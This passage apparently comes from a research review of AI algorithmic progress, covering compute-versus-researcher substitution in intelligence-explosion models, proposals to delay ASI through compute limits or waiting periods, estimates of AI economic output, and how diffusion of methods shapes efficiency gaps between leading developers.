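In the second version, experiments become more expensive as the largest models grow, so cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make experiments cheaper. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

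If the first version is right, AI researchers could cause an explosion with fixed compute whenever r is above 1. If the second is right, an explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as efficiency rises, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck, because they raise the effective compute of a company's research and of its largest model by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

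Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, which controls for training compute, because its estimate of σ then depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. The study also has the same selection problem as other observational estimates.

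Experiments could provide better evidence than more statistics on the same few companies. A developer could randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and compare the improvements they find. It could also test whether methods found in small runs still work in large ones. Researchers could vary data and algorithms separately, because an explosion would be less likely if most past progress came from data that AI systems can't easily produce. Ho similarly calls for larger ablations and for studies of researchers who are short of compute. The main obstacle is cost, since testing a method at frontier scale requires a training run of that size.

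These models are already informing proposals to slow AI down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In its example, a company currently spends 64 percent of its compute on such research, so the limit would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. With compute growing 4× a year, this is equivalent to about one year of growth. The delay could be much shorter if companies can easily substitute researchers' labor for compute.

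*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to assess a proposed wait before companies use each new AI model for research. The delay to ASI is short because companies continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

### Algorithmic progress in a measure of AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses the efficiency rate to measure AI's economic output. It estimates that American spending on AI compute grew 142 percent in 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,271 percent.

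They assume companies divide compute equally between running models and research, which includes training. For the research half, they multiply growth in physical compute by Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, and get growth of 788 percent. For the half spent running models, they find that the price per token at a fixed level of capability falls 35-fold a year. Because answers become 2.2 times longer each year, the effective price falls about 16-fold, and output grows 3,754 percent. The headline figure is the average of the two growth rates.

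The next table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress in training.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of research and training output | Growth of all AI output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 214% | 2,000% |
| About 3×, as published | 788% | 2,271% |
| 10× | 3,040% | 3,400% |
| 50× | 15,600% | 9,700% |

Lowering the rate makes little difference because the fall in prices for running models accounts for most of the total growth. That price adjustment is just as uncertain. Replacing 16× with the 5.3× that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond would make total growth about 1,000 percent.

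These percentages don't measure growth in economic value, because a model with ten times the effective compute isn't necessarily worth ten times as much to its users. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would add 4 percentage points to American growth in 2025 if they passed directly into final output, and they treat that figure as an upper bound.

### What gaps between developers add

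Forecasting the most capable models requires the leading developer's rate of improvement, which can differ from the field's. Suppose the leader's methods become three times as efficient in a year, while its followers go from a quarter of the leader's efficiency to half. The followers' methods have then become six times as efficient, so a forecaster who applied the followers' rate to the leader would expect twice the gain that the leader made.

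The leader may also benefit from its followers' methods. Suppose developer P has secret methods that halve the compute it needs, Q has different ones that cut it to a third, and their methods are otherwise the same. The measured gap is 1.5×. If the savings multiply when the methods are combined, sharing them would double Q's efficiency and triple P's. Developers can therefore have a lot of unshared progress even when the gap between them is small. But sharing it produces a one-time gain, which for Q is worth a little over three months of progress if effective compute grows 12× a year.

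How much stays unshared depends on how quickly methods spread. If the leader makes every advance first and its rivals adopt each one L years later, and efficiency grows m-fold a year, then

leader's efficiency gap = m^L

Accounts of how long Anthropic took to catch up on reasoning models range from two weeks to a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, those delays imply efficiency gaps of 1.1× to 10×.

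The formula also provides a check on the largest measured gaps. At 3× a year, the 27-fold gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek would require a three-year delay. That is longer than the period the data covers, so most of the gap probably comes from errors in the compute figures.

How quickly methods spread also determines how much a forecast should change if the leading developer pauses. If rivals with similar compute learn its methods within two weeks, they can match its best model after one more training run and then continue to improve. If they are a year behind, progress at the frontier could stop for most of that year.
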